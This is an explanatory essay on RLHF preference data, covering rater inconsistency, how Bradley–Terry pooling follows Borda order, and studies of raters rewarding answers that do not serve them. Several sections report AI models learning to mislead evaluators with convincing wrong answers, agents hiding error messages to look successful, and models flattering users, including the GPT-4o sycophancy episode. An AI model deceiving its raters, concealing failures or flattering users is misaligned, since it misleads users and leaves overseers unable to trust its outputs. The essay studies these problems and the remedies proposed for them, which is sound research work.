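An agreement rate doesn't show whether raters disagree because they make mistakes or because they have different preferences. Suppose everyone has the same preferences but makes random mistakes, so that each rater picks the better answer 84% of the time. Two raters will then agree 0.84² + 0.16² = 73% of the time. Now suppose nobody makes mistakes, but 84% of people prefer one answer in each pair and 16% prefer the other. Two raters will again agree 73% of the time.

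Asking the same people again would separate the two explanations. They would match their earlier choices 73% of the time under the first and always under the second. Few datasets include such repeats. The ten people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* picked the same side again 68% of the time overall. They repeated 34 of 46 strong preferences (74%) but only 17 of 29 slight ones (59%), with a switch to "about the same" counted as a change. The difference makes sense, though with so few comparisons it could be chance. The researchers therefore used only the strong preferences in their main tests, which left 291 pairs.

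If these ten people are typical, much of the disagreement between raters could come from individuals being inconsistent in their own judgements. Two raters with identical tastes who were as inconsistent as this group would agree only about 68% of the time.

Agreement rates also limit how well a reward model can predict individual choices, but that limit can be higher than the agreement rate itself. In both examples above, a model that always predicted the more popular answer would be right 84% of the time, even though raters agree with each other only 73% of the time. The limit would be as low as 73% if raters were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on all the others. OpenAI's reward models predicted 72.4% of choices by raters whose data they were trained on and 69.6% of choices by other raters. The models may have been close to the limit or more than ten points below it, depending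 on how raters' disagreements were spread across pairs.

### What pooling does to different preferences

To study differences in taste, researchers need to know who gave each judgement. PRISM, a dataset that Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, was designed to record this. Its 1,500 participants, from 75 countries, first answered a survey about themselves and what they wanted from AI. They then held about 8,000 conversations with 21 language models, on subjects that included values and controversial issues, and scored the answers from 1 to 100. Several models answered each opening prompt, so participants scored different answers to the same question. Each score is linked to the participant's survey, so researchers can compare groups or examine one person's scores. Chua and colleagues cite PRISM as evidence that preferences about AI are subjective and depend on context.

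Most reward models don't account for who the rater was. Suppose 60 raters rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and another 40 rank them B, C, A. The developer collects an equal number of comparisons for each pair and fits a Bradley–Terry model to all of them.

| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first answer | Bradley–Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
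| B against C | 100% | 82% |

B wins 70% of its comparisons, A wins 60% and C wins 20%. With C's reward set to 0, the best-fitting rewards are about 1.24 for A and 1.55 for B. Training will therefore push the policy towards B, even though most raters prefer A to B.

A voting rule called the Borda count gives the same order. With three options, each voter gives 2 points to their first choice, 1 to their second and none to their last. B gets 140 points, A gets 120 and C gets 40. Dividing these totals by the maximum of 200 gives the win rates of 70%, 60% and 20%.

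Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2024), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that this happens in general when raters differ in ways the reward model can't observe. When developers sample all pairs equally, it happens because the best-fitting rewards imply the same overall win rate for each answer as the data do. An answer with a higher reward also has a higher implied win rate, so the rewards rank the answers by win rate, which is the Borda order.

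The developer's choice of comparisons can therefore determine whether the policy learns to favour A or B. Nobody ranks C first, but without it A would beat B by 0.41 points of reward. A would also come first if the developer compared A with B more than twice as often as each of the other pairs.

B may still be a reasonable choice, because no rater put it last, while 40 of the 100 put A last. But a developer who wanted majority rule would pick A, and one who cared about strength of preference would need to know how much the 40 dislike A. OpenAI's researchers warn that average preferences may be the wrong target, for example when a text mainly affects a minority group whose members' views should perhaps count for more. They could not see splits between raters in most of their own data, because cost usually limited them to one contractor per comparison.

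### Answers without a settled preference

The voting example assumes that all 100 raters have a ranking to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on sixty years of research on surveys and decisions to question this assumption in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*.

A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion on the question. The political scientist Philip Converse described the problem in 1964, after finding that people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. People may answer anyway to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Adding an "I don't know" option to a survey can change the results considerably.

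A constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering, from whatever considerations come to mind. In a classic example, people choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when told it has a 10% death rate. People can also choose one option but score the other higher. Their answers reflect real concerns, though a different wording or occasion might have brought other concerns to mind.

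If someone would choose A over B in 75% of contexts, Ghafouri and colleagues consider it defensible to train on that as a weak preference, and Bradley–Terry can represent it. A non-attitude, by contrast, has no underlying preference to estimate. A model shouldn't learn choices that depend on the order of the answers or the wording of the question, even though that dependence is consistent.

Raters may also disagree because they read the question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Each may answer consistently and sincerely, so their disagreement looks like a difference in taste, but they might agree if the instructions defined the word.

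### The same rater, the same answer

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. They used a language model's embeddings to find similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points, about one standard deviation of the differences between a person's scores.

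PRISM contains 44 cases in which a person scored the same answer from the same model to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. The average difference was 35 points. The researchers sorted the cases by hand.

| Classification | Cases | Example | One rater's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | "Hello", answered with a greeting and an offer of help | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model | 87, 54 |
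| Measurement artefact, such as not reading the answer | 4 | An answer that only repeated the prompt | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | An answer agreeing with a remark about people who lead insurrections | 63, 85 |

It is hard to see what stable opinion could produce the three scores for the greeting. But the 44 cases can't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected them for their differing scores and don't report how many identical repeats received similar scores. The classification also depended partly on whether the researchers could imagine a person having a preference about the content. They classified all 18 cases with greetings, thanks and similar remarks as non-attitudes, largely because they couldn't imagine such a preference.

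PRISM participants scored several models' answers together at the start of a conversation, so they may have judged each answer relative to the others, which could also explain some of these differences. An ordinary greeting might get 100 beside a strange reply and 50 beside a warmer one. Such scores would be poor measures of absolute quality, but the person's order of preference could still be stable.

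The PluriHarms analysis tested the effect of wording with seven pairs of similar prompts. In three pairs, the researchers considered the two prompts equivalent, but raters' scores for them differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of 281 judgements. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. In the other four pairs, one prompt was meant to be clearly worse, but 7.9% of judgements scored it more than 15 points lower than the milder one.

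One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and those decisions are open to question. In a pair about finding weaknesses in an app, one prompt specified "without exploiting them" and the other asked for detailed steps. The average scores were almost identical (48.2 and 49.3), so the wording had no consistent effect on the group, but 22.2% of people scored the two prompts more than 30 points apart. PluriHarms has no exact repeats, so it is unclear how many of these people would have changed their score if shown the same prompt twice.

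For the reactor prompts, the averages were 79.6 and 64.7, which is better evidence that wording has an effect, provided the requests really are equivalent. In a small follow-up survey, one of two pairs showed a significant effect. Ghafouri and colleagues report that about 13% of the survey's participants were inconsistent, but that is only two of the 15.

### How common inconsistency is

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median PRISM participant gave conflicting scores on 56.4% of similar pairs, and conclude that inconsistency is routine. The 56.4% figure is hard to reconcile with their count of 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683, or 19.9%. It is close to the rate in an appendix, where 54.9% of 43,933 pairs were inconsistent.

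The larger set appears to be matched on prompts alone, so it would include different models' answers to the same prompt, which participants had good reason to score differently. The rate also stays between 54% and 55% whether the prompts are loosely similar or identical, whereas a measure of inconsistency should fall as the prompts become more alike.

The PluriHarms rate has a similar flaw. PluriHarms counts 240 of 673 pairs (35.7%) as inconsistent, with a median of 36.7% per person, but these figures include the four pairs in which one prompt was meant to be worse. In about 106 of the 240 cases, the person scored the worse prompt more than 15 points higher, which the wording analysis counts as correct.

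The 19.9% for PRISM and the 16.7% for strong differences on equivalent PluriHarms prompts are therefore more reliable than the rates per person, and they still indicate substantial inconsistency. Both figures come from scores, though, and people may be more consistent when they compare two answers directly. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that comparing two concrete answers can be easier than stating an abstract opinion.

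### Whether filtering changes the verdict

The paper's most practical claim is that removing inconsistent raters reverses the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. To measure inconsistency here, the researchers grouped prompts into themes such as privacy and self-harm. For each person and theme, they calculated:

inconsistency = variance of the person's scores within the theme / expected variance in random sets of the person's scores

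A value near 1 means the person's scores vary as much within a theme as across random prompts. People with lower values gave higher harm scores on average, with a correlation of −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency doesn't just add random noise to the pooled judgements but makes them too permissive.

However, prompts within a theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. A person who carefully separates mild privacy questions from serious ones will have a higher value than someone who gives every privacy prompt the same score. When people score most harmful prompts near 100, their scores also have little room to vary, which could produce much of the correlation. A high value therefore doesn't show that a person is unreliable.

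The effect sizes are also uncertain. The paper's abstract describes a shift of over 13 points from filtering, but 13.2 points is the difference between the more consistent half of raters and the less consistent half. Removing one half would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

To get a verdict on each prompt, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters and took the majority, counting scores above 50 as harmful. The verdict changed on 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half of the raters, and on 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so 17 would be 11%. The two counts together make 18.7%, which may be the source of the published figure. The researchers don't compare these results with draws from a random half of the raters, which would also change some verdicts on prompts with scores near 50.

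They did not retrain a reward model either, and they leave open whether filtering would improve one. Screening people in advance looks unpromising, because age, education, politics and other traits explained very little of the variation in the inconsistency measure.

### Noise models, inattention and averaging

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should exclude non-attitudes, improve the questions that produce constructed preferences and fix confusing tasks, because each kind of response needs a different remedy. One objection is that richer statistical models can already handle this kind of noise, for instance by estimating how reliable each rater is and how hard each question is. They reply that such models only adjust how much each label counts.

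For training, though, that adjustment may often be enough. A noise model that learned that choices between greetings are random would give them almost no weight, which is close to excluding them. The more serious obstacle is that one judgement per pair is too little data for either a noise model or a person sorting cases by hand to identify random choices reliably.

Another objection is that the inconsistent raters weren't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks, and that it varies with content and wording. But someone who passes a check can still become careless later, especially when rating something as dull as a greeting. A careless score is as uninformative as one that reflects a non-attitude, where the rater has no real opinion, so the distinction matters mainly for deciding whether to change the raters or the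 questions.

Errors that most raters share do not average out, even over a large amount of data. The reactor prompts illustrate this better than the filtering analysis, since a 15-point difference remained after averaging 91 people's scores.

Measuring how consistently a dataset's raters repeat their own judgements need not cost much. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of items, with at least 20 others in between. In their example, five raters each judge 2,000 items at $0.50 per judgement, which costs $5,000. Repeating 5% of the items adds $250.

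The suggested minimum of 15 to 20 repeats per rater is too low for judging individuals. If a rater's true consistency is 70%, an estimate from 20 repeats has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. With the example's 100 repeats per rater, the margin is about 9 points. All 500 repeats together would measure the whole group's consistency to within about 4 points.

Asking raters to judge the same items twice would not identify a rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative", or one who reliably prefers flattering answers. Interviewing a few raters about how they understood the question could reveal the first problem, and asking separately about accuracy, completeness and clarity could reduce it.

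## When people prefer answers that do not serve them

Even when raters choose consistently, a reward model that learns their choices accurately can reward answers that don't help people. Raters sometimes can't see what is wrong with an answer, or are influenced more by its length, confidence or agreeableness than by its content. Some answers also please people when they read them but turn out badly later.

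### Errors that raters miss

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model's wrong answers harder to recognise. In a reading task, the model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In a programming task, it wrote code to solve a problem.

For the reading task, the researchers trained one policy with a reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes and another with a reward model based on people's verdicts on similar arguments. They had too few human judgements of programs, so they rewarded each program that passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark. A pilot study had shown that people also check programs with a few easy tests.

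Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer about a passage, with the passage in front of them. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. They earned more money for correct verdicts.

| Task and source of reward | Change in share of answers approved | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
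| Reading, verdicts on arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed. The last two columns cover only the questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF. A person guessing between two options would approve half of the wrong reading answers, so after RLHF the readers did worse than guessing.

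The evaluators don't seem to have become careless. The students spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF and wrote slightly more tests for them. But those programs were harder to read, and wrong ones could pass every test a student thought of. One program that fooled a student passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, while the earlier model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3% and did not fool the student. In the reading task, the trained models' arguments were more consistent and their invented evidence was more believable.

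*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a later ICLR Blogposts check of the code, found serious problems with the reading task. The training program cut each passage to 482 tokens (words or word fragments), about a tenth of the average length. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models received none of the passage, so they could only reward arguments that sounded right.

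The critics reran the Chatbot Arena version with the full passage and a newer model, and let the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%. When they kept the newer model but went back to shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

The original reading experiment is therefore weak evidence about ordinary RLHF. It shows what happens when the policy can't find the right answer and the reward model can't check it. But the rerun covered only one of the three settings and involved no human judges, so it leaves open whether a policy that is right 72% of the time is unusually convincing when it is wrong.

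The programming result has held up somewhat better. The program cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the solutions, which may have encouraged dense code. But passing two easy tests is a realistic substitute for a hurried rater's approval. It correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 correlation between two people's verdicts.

### Slower checking and help from AI

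Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for being correct, and these models became more accurate and misled people far less often when wrong. Groups of three to five people with no time limit supplied the correct answers for the reading task, and people who could take their time supplied the programming tests. More careful judgement can therefore remove much of the problem, but it is too expensive to use for every answer.

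The study provides less evidence about expertise because the judges were experienced readers and programmers, and the researchers did not compare them with more or less skilled people.

AI could make careful checking easier by writing critiques, generating tests or arguing the other side. Wen and colleagues point out that most studies of such help have not tested it on subtle, misleading errors. They tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity, but it did little better than guessing on the programs in their experiment. A detector of this kind had earlier scored 99.3%, on a measure where guessing scores 50%, when used on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code.

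### When hiding an error earns more than fixing it

More time doesn't help raters who can't see the evidence. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses raters who see only part of what happened. Users of a chatbot that searches the web are in this position when they rate an answer without seeing the pages it was based on.

Their main example is an agent that installs software and can suppress error messages, while the rater sees only a log. In the following version, which uses invented values, the rater believes that when a log is clean, the installation worked 90% of the time and failed 10% of the time.

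| What the agent does | What the log shows | True value | Value the rater expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs without trouble | Nothing unusual | 10 | 8.9 |
| Meets an error and fixes it | The error and the repair | 8 | 8 |
| Meets an error and hides it | Nothing unusual | −1 | 8.9 |

The rater values a clean log at 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−1) = 8.9, because they think 90% of clean logs are successes, worth 10, and 10% hide a failure, worth −1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the rater picks the hidden failure over the honest repair 71% of the time, and the reward model learns to score hiding the error 0.9 higher than fixing it. Adding raters doesn't help, because they all see the same log. Fixing the error would score higher only if the rater suspected that more than 18% of clean logs hid a failure.

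The right level of suspicion also changes during training. As the policy learns to hide errors, a clean log becomes weaker evidence of success, and a rater who still trusts 90% of clean logs will be wrong more and more often. Lang and colleagues show that the problem would disappear if the rater knew exactly how the policy behaves and reasoned perfectly from that knowledge, but real raters don't have it.

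Too much suspicion causes a different problem. Suppose a successful installation normally produces no message, and the rater assumes that silence means the agent skipped the job. The agent can then get more reward by printing a long report that the user doesn't want. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting going through last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

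They prove that RLHF with such raters must lead to one of these problems whenever it prefers a policy that is not really the best. The proof starts from this identity:

apparent value = true value + average overestimate − average underestimate

If a policy looks better to raters than the best policy but is actually worse, raters either overestimate it more than the best policy or underestimate it less. Lang and colleagues call the first case "deceptive inflation" and the second "overjustification". Both can occur without any intent on the model's part. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same log. The argument also extends to DPO.

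One remedy is to include the rater's beliefs in the formula that turns choices into rewards. Lang and colleagues tried this with simulated raters in four cases. Ordinary RLHF chose the wrong action in all four, and the corrected version chose the right one in three, although the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck. They also knew exactly what the simulated raters believed, whereas a developer would have to guess what real raters believe.

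Even if developers know exactly what a rater believes, they may not be able to work out what the rater prefers. If a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, developers can't learn from the rater's choices between logs how much the rater minds the suppression. They can instead show raters more of what happened. Lang and colleagues suggest collecting some judgements based on full records, which cost more to collect, alongside many cheaper ones based on partial records.

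### Length, confidence and agreement

Raters can also give too much weight to how an answer is written, even when they have all the relevant information. Wen and colleagues cite studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, long or sycophantic. They also describe a 2023 experiment in which a reward model trained on votes from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange led a policy to write longer but worse answers.

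*Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured several kinds of misleading writing. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers received the top rating of 5, an increase of 48% over the baseline. On shopping questions, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and "paltering", which means misleading people with statements that are literally true. The same training therefore raised ratings and increased misleading writing, but this doesn't show that raters liked the answers because they were misleading.

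Length is the easiest of these features to correct for because a program can measure it. If raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, the extra length adds ln(60/40), or about 0.41 points, to the reward, and a developer can subtract that amount. Correcting for length reversed most of the wins that Zhang and colleagues reported for their alternative to Bradley–Terry.

Correcting for length bias is hard because it requires deciding which answers are equally good. An answer about freezing rice may be longer because it repeats itself or because it includes the safety advice. A correction that treats all extra length as bias would penalise the safety advice as well as the repetition.

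Confidence and agreement are harder to correct for because a model should sound confident about well-established facts and agree with users who are correct. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) therefore count agreement as sycophancy only when the user has stated or implied a false belief and the model agrees with it.

Researchers tested public reward models on factual questions that included a mistaken suggestion from the user. For each question, a model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The endorsing answers received a higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The rate was slightly higher when the user asked whether the model was sure of its first answer.

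The reward models still favoured the correction on most prompts, so optimising against them doesn't increase agreement with mistakes on every prompt. Shapira and colleagues confirmed this by sampling several answers from another model and keeping the one with the highest reward. As they sampled more, agreement rose on the prompts where the reward models had scored it above correction and fell on the others.

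These results are about reward models, not raters. Shapira and colleagues cite earlier evidence about people from Sharma and colleagues, who found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities. Raters may do this to be supportive or because they share the user's mistake.

If shared mistakes are a large part of the problem, it should be worst when people rate answers to their own questions. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but have not tested it. If they are right, feedback from users would be riskier than feedback from hired raters, who usually judge answers to other people's prompts.

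### How a slight bias becomes a strong one

Suppose that 62% of the time, raters choose an answer that agrees with a user's mistake over one that corrects it. The agreeing answer then has a reward about 0.5 higher. If every agreeing answer has this advantage, the best policy's odds of agreeing are e^(0.5/β) times the reference model's, where β is the constant that holds the policy close to the reference model.

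| Agreement before training | After training with β at 0.5 | After training with β at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 60% |
| 30% | 54% | 98% |

A model that rarely agrees with users' mistakes before RLHF is less likely to learn to do so, because it produces few such answers for training to reinforce. Strong enough optimisation will still make those answers more common.

Counting votes can also give the wrong impression of the bias. Suppose agreeing answers win 60% of the votes in each of nine pairs. In a tenth pair, the agreeing answer also contains dangerous advice and wins only 1%. Agreeing answers win 54% of the votes overall, but their average reward is slightly lower than that of the corrections, because the tenth pair's reward gap of 4.6 against agreement outweighs the nine gaps of 0.4 in its favour.

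Under very weak optimisation, the average reward determines whether agreement rises or falls, and it falls slightly. At the β values in the table, the policy almost stops giving the dangerous answer but gives the nine milder ones more often, so agreement increases overall. Raters can therefore train a model to flatter even when they decisively reject the worst flattery.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. In the simple example, a penalty of 0.5 cancels the reward advantage of agreeing and keeps agreement at 30%. They prove that, among policies that don't increase agreement, the right penalty gives the one closest to the policy ordinary RLHF would produce.

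They did not train a model this way, but they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy when a system picked the best of several answers. The penalty requires a reliable detector of agreement, and a policy may learn to exploit the detector's errors. A developer must also know which of the user's beliefs are false, which is possible for trivia questions but much harder for a dispute between two friends.

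### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that gave more weight to users' approval. The company began releasing the update in ChatGPT on 24 April. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

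The update combined several changes, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift. The model's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the effects worse too.

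OpenAI called this an early assessment and didn't publish an experiment that removed only the thumbs data. The account is therefore good evidence that the company trained on thumbs data and released a sycophantic model, but it can't show how much of the sycophancy that data caused.

OpenAI's testing before the release failed to catch the update's sycophancy. The company gave the update to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how much they used the product. The users seemed to like it. But if users reward flattery with a thumbs up, their ratings will make a flattering model look better in testing as well as in training. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy among its checks.

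Some of OpenAI's expert testers had noticed something that user approval had missed. To them, the model "felt" slightly off, although they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results from users and released the model anyway, a decision it later called wrong. It promised to let such concerns block a release even when the measurements look good.

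OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. How well that works depends on how a developer measures satisfaction. Continued use is an obvious measure, but people may also come back for the flattery.

### Advice that people like

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a personal conflict and read advice that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, they described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or critical.

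The table shows the effect of sycophantic advice, in points on scales from 1 to 7.

| Outcome | First imagined-conflict study | Second imagined-conflict study | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in having been right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the advice | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning for more | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

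Training on quality ratings or return visits would therefore favour the sycophantic version. Telling people that the advice came from an AI lowered their opinion of it but did not weaken its effect on their judgement. A neutral, machine-like tone did not significantly change that effect either. Participants often called the sycophantic models "objective" or "fair".

Each participant saw and rated only one kind of advice, so the experiments don't show which kind people would choose if they saw both side by side, as RLHF raters usually do. The sycophantic answers were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, and some participants might have noticed its absence if they had also seen an answer that included it.

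Whether the advice did harm depends partly on the researchers' judgement. The imagined conflicts came from Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, so there is some basis for saying an apology was due. Nobody made such a judgement about the real conflicts, and a participant whose friend had treated them badly might have been right not to apologise.

The experiments also had no neutral advice for comparison, because participants often took neutral answers as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people doubt themselves, and flattery may have a smaller effect than the table suggests. The researchers measured people's intentions right after the advice and didn't follow up on what happened to the relationships. The result that people rated the sycophantic advice more highly doesn't depend on any of these judgements.

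Such flattery is common. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 AI models 2,000 Reddit posts in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models endorsed the poster's actions in 51% of cases.

### Judging advice after its consequences

If people's approval changes once they know what happened, one solution is to ask them later. But waiting is slow, and some consequences are too serious to allow just to collect a label. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore simulates the consequences and shows them to raters before they rate the answer.

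Their main test used a chatbot as a shopping assistant. A customer needs a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and has to rely on the chatbot to find out which products have it. A customer who rates the conversation immediately can judge only what the chatbot said, so the chatbot can earn a high rating by falsely claiming that a television has 8K.

With hindsight feedback, a program simulates the purchase and shows the rater whether the television meets the requirement before they give a judgement. The simulation doesn't rely on what the chatbot told the customer, so false claims can't improve the outcome. Liang and colleagues argue that even an imperfect simulation removes the incentive to oversell, because the chatbot can't influence the simulation's errors.

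A language model played the customer and the rater during training. When feedback was immediate, simulated satisfaction rose while the benefit to the customer fell. The researchers then tested two trained models on 200 people, with 100 using each model.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating after the conversation, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
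| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate, based on returning the product | 64% | 23% |
| Utility, by the researchers' formula | −0.16 | 0.43 |

Hindsight training cut regret by almost two thirds. People liked the two models equally at first, so ordinary ratings would not have shown which one was better. The study did not test the model before either kind of training, so it can't show how much of the regret immediate feedback had caused.

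Liang and colleagues chose the formula for the utility in the last row. A purchase that fails the requirement scores −1, and no purchase scores 0. A suitable purchase scores the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $1,000 when $800 would have been enough scores 0.8. Another formula might treat a slightly unsuitable television as better than none. The later ratings and the returns are stronger evidence because participants made those judgements themselves, although the researchers had assigned the requirements.

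The method also had some effect on tasks it was not designed for. On the TrustLLM benchmark, the model's average score for avoiding false statements was 0.50 after hindsight training and 0.43 after training on immediate feedback. Its sycophancy score, where lower is better, improved only from 0.700 to 0.667.

This approach suits shopping because a product either has 8K resolution or it doesn't. For advice about a quarrel, a simulation would have to predict how the other person would respond to an apology and whether it would improve the friendship. If a language model makes that prediction, its assumptions about what is good for people become part of the feedback. Hindsight also can't help when the consequences stay hidden, such as when a user never discovers an installation error.

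Data on real regret is also hard to collect. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025, notes that people may act on an AI's guidance and regret it without returning to the conversation to say so. Its estimates imply that about 1 in 1,300 conversations had the potential to severely distort a user's view of reality. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of them daily. The figure counts conversations that the researchers' method classed as risky, and they found lower rates of actual harm.

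## Whether preferences can stand in for values

Some people who rated the shopping chatbot highly changed their minds once they learned what they had bought, so their first ratings were poor evidence even of their own preferences. Developers often describe RLHF as a way to align AI models with human values, which is a larger claim than aligning them with preferences, because even a well-informed preference differs from a value.

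### From a click to a value

Suppose a woman who writes short stories asks a chatbot what it thinks of her latest one. Answer A praises the story, and answer B criticises it line by line. She chooses A, although she said in a survey that she wants blunt criticism. Suppose also that the editors who rejected her earlier stories all disliked the endings, and that detailed criticism usually makes her abandon a draft. If she knew both facts, she would want comments only on the ending. She cares most about writing honestly about the town she grew up in.

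| | What it is | In the example | How a developer could learn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | The option a person picks | Answer A | Record the click |
| Stated preference | What they say they prefer | Blunt criticism | Ask |
| Informed preference | What they would prefer if they knew the relevant facts | Comments on the ending only | Estimate it, or give them the facts and ask |
| Value | Something they consider worth caring about, which gives them reasons to choose | Honest writing about her home town | Ask for their reasons, or infer it from many choices |

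The writer's value can guide answers to questions she hasn't asked yet. If she next wonders whether a happier ending would help the story sell, her preferences about feedback are no help, but a model could use her value to raise the question of whether a happy ending would still be honest.

Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, distinguishes revealed preferences, which economists infer from what people choose, from ideal preferences, which people would have if they were rational and informed. A hired rater's click is formally a choice, but it is more like a statement of preference, because the rater doesn't have to live with the answer.

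### The case for preferences

Developers can record choices and statements directly, but they usually have to infer values and informed preferences. Relying on preferences also seems to keep the developer's own ideals out of the model, because nobody at the company has to decide whether the writer should care more about honesty or sales. Li connects this approach to a tradition in economics that treats satisfying people's preferences as a proxy for their welfare. Critics of that tradition reply that people can be misinformed, or can lower their hopes to fit bad circumstances.

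There is also a mathematical argument. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences satisfy four axioms, a single number for each outcome is enough to represent them. The axioms cover gambles as well as guaranteed outcomes. In the table, A ≽ B means that A is at least as good as B, A ≻ B means that A is better, and pA + (1 − p)C is a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise.

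| Axiom | What it requires | What pairwise labels do to it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both | Strain it, because a forced choice records a winner even when the rater can't rank the answers |
| Transitivity | If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C | Strain it when they form circles, though few datasets can reveal one |
| Continuity | If A ≻ B ≻ C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | Leave it untested, because raters don't compare gambles |
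| Independence | A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C, for any C and any p above 0 | Leave it untested for the same reason |

If all four axioms hold, each outcome can be given a number, called its utility, so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility. Suppose the best of three answers has a utility of 1 and the worst has 0. If the person is indifferent between getting the middle answer for certain and a gamble with an 80% chance of the best and a 20% chance of the worst, the middle answer has a utility of 0.8.

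Lambert says that RLHF relies on this theorem to justify fitting a single reward, even though almost none of its conditions hold, because preferences drift, depend on framing, can be intransitive and have many dimensions. Intransitive preferences violate an axiom, while drift and framing mean that there is no single ordering for the axioms to describe. Having many dimensions is compatible with all four axioms, provided the person can always weigh one dimension against another.

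Even if raters satisfied every axiom, the theorem would not justify the particular numbers that a reward model learns. In the theorem, choices between gambles determine how far apart two utilities are, whereas the gap between two Bradley–Terry rewards depends on how consistently raters choose one answer over the other. Reinforcement learning then maximises the average reward as if reward were a utility.

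### Choices that don't reveal preferences

Some economists defined a preference as whatever a person's choices reveal, to avoid making claims about people's minds. In *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*, Amartya Sen (1973) objected that choices can follow from something other than preference. One of his cases is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two prisoners gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither confesses than if both do. If both stay silent, an observer who infers preferences from choices would conclude that each cares about the other's sentence. But each might care only about their own sentence and be following a moral rule against betrayal.

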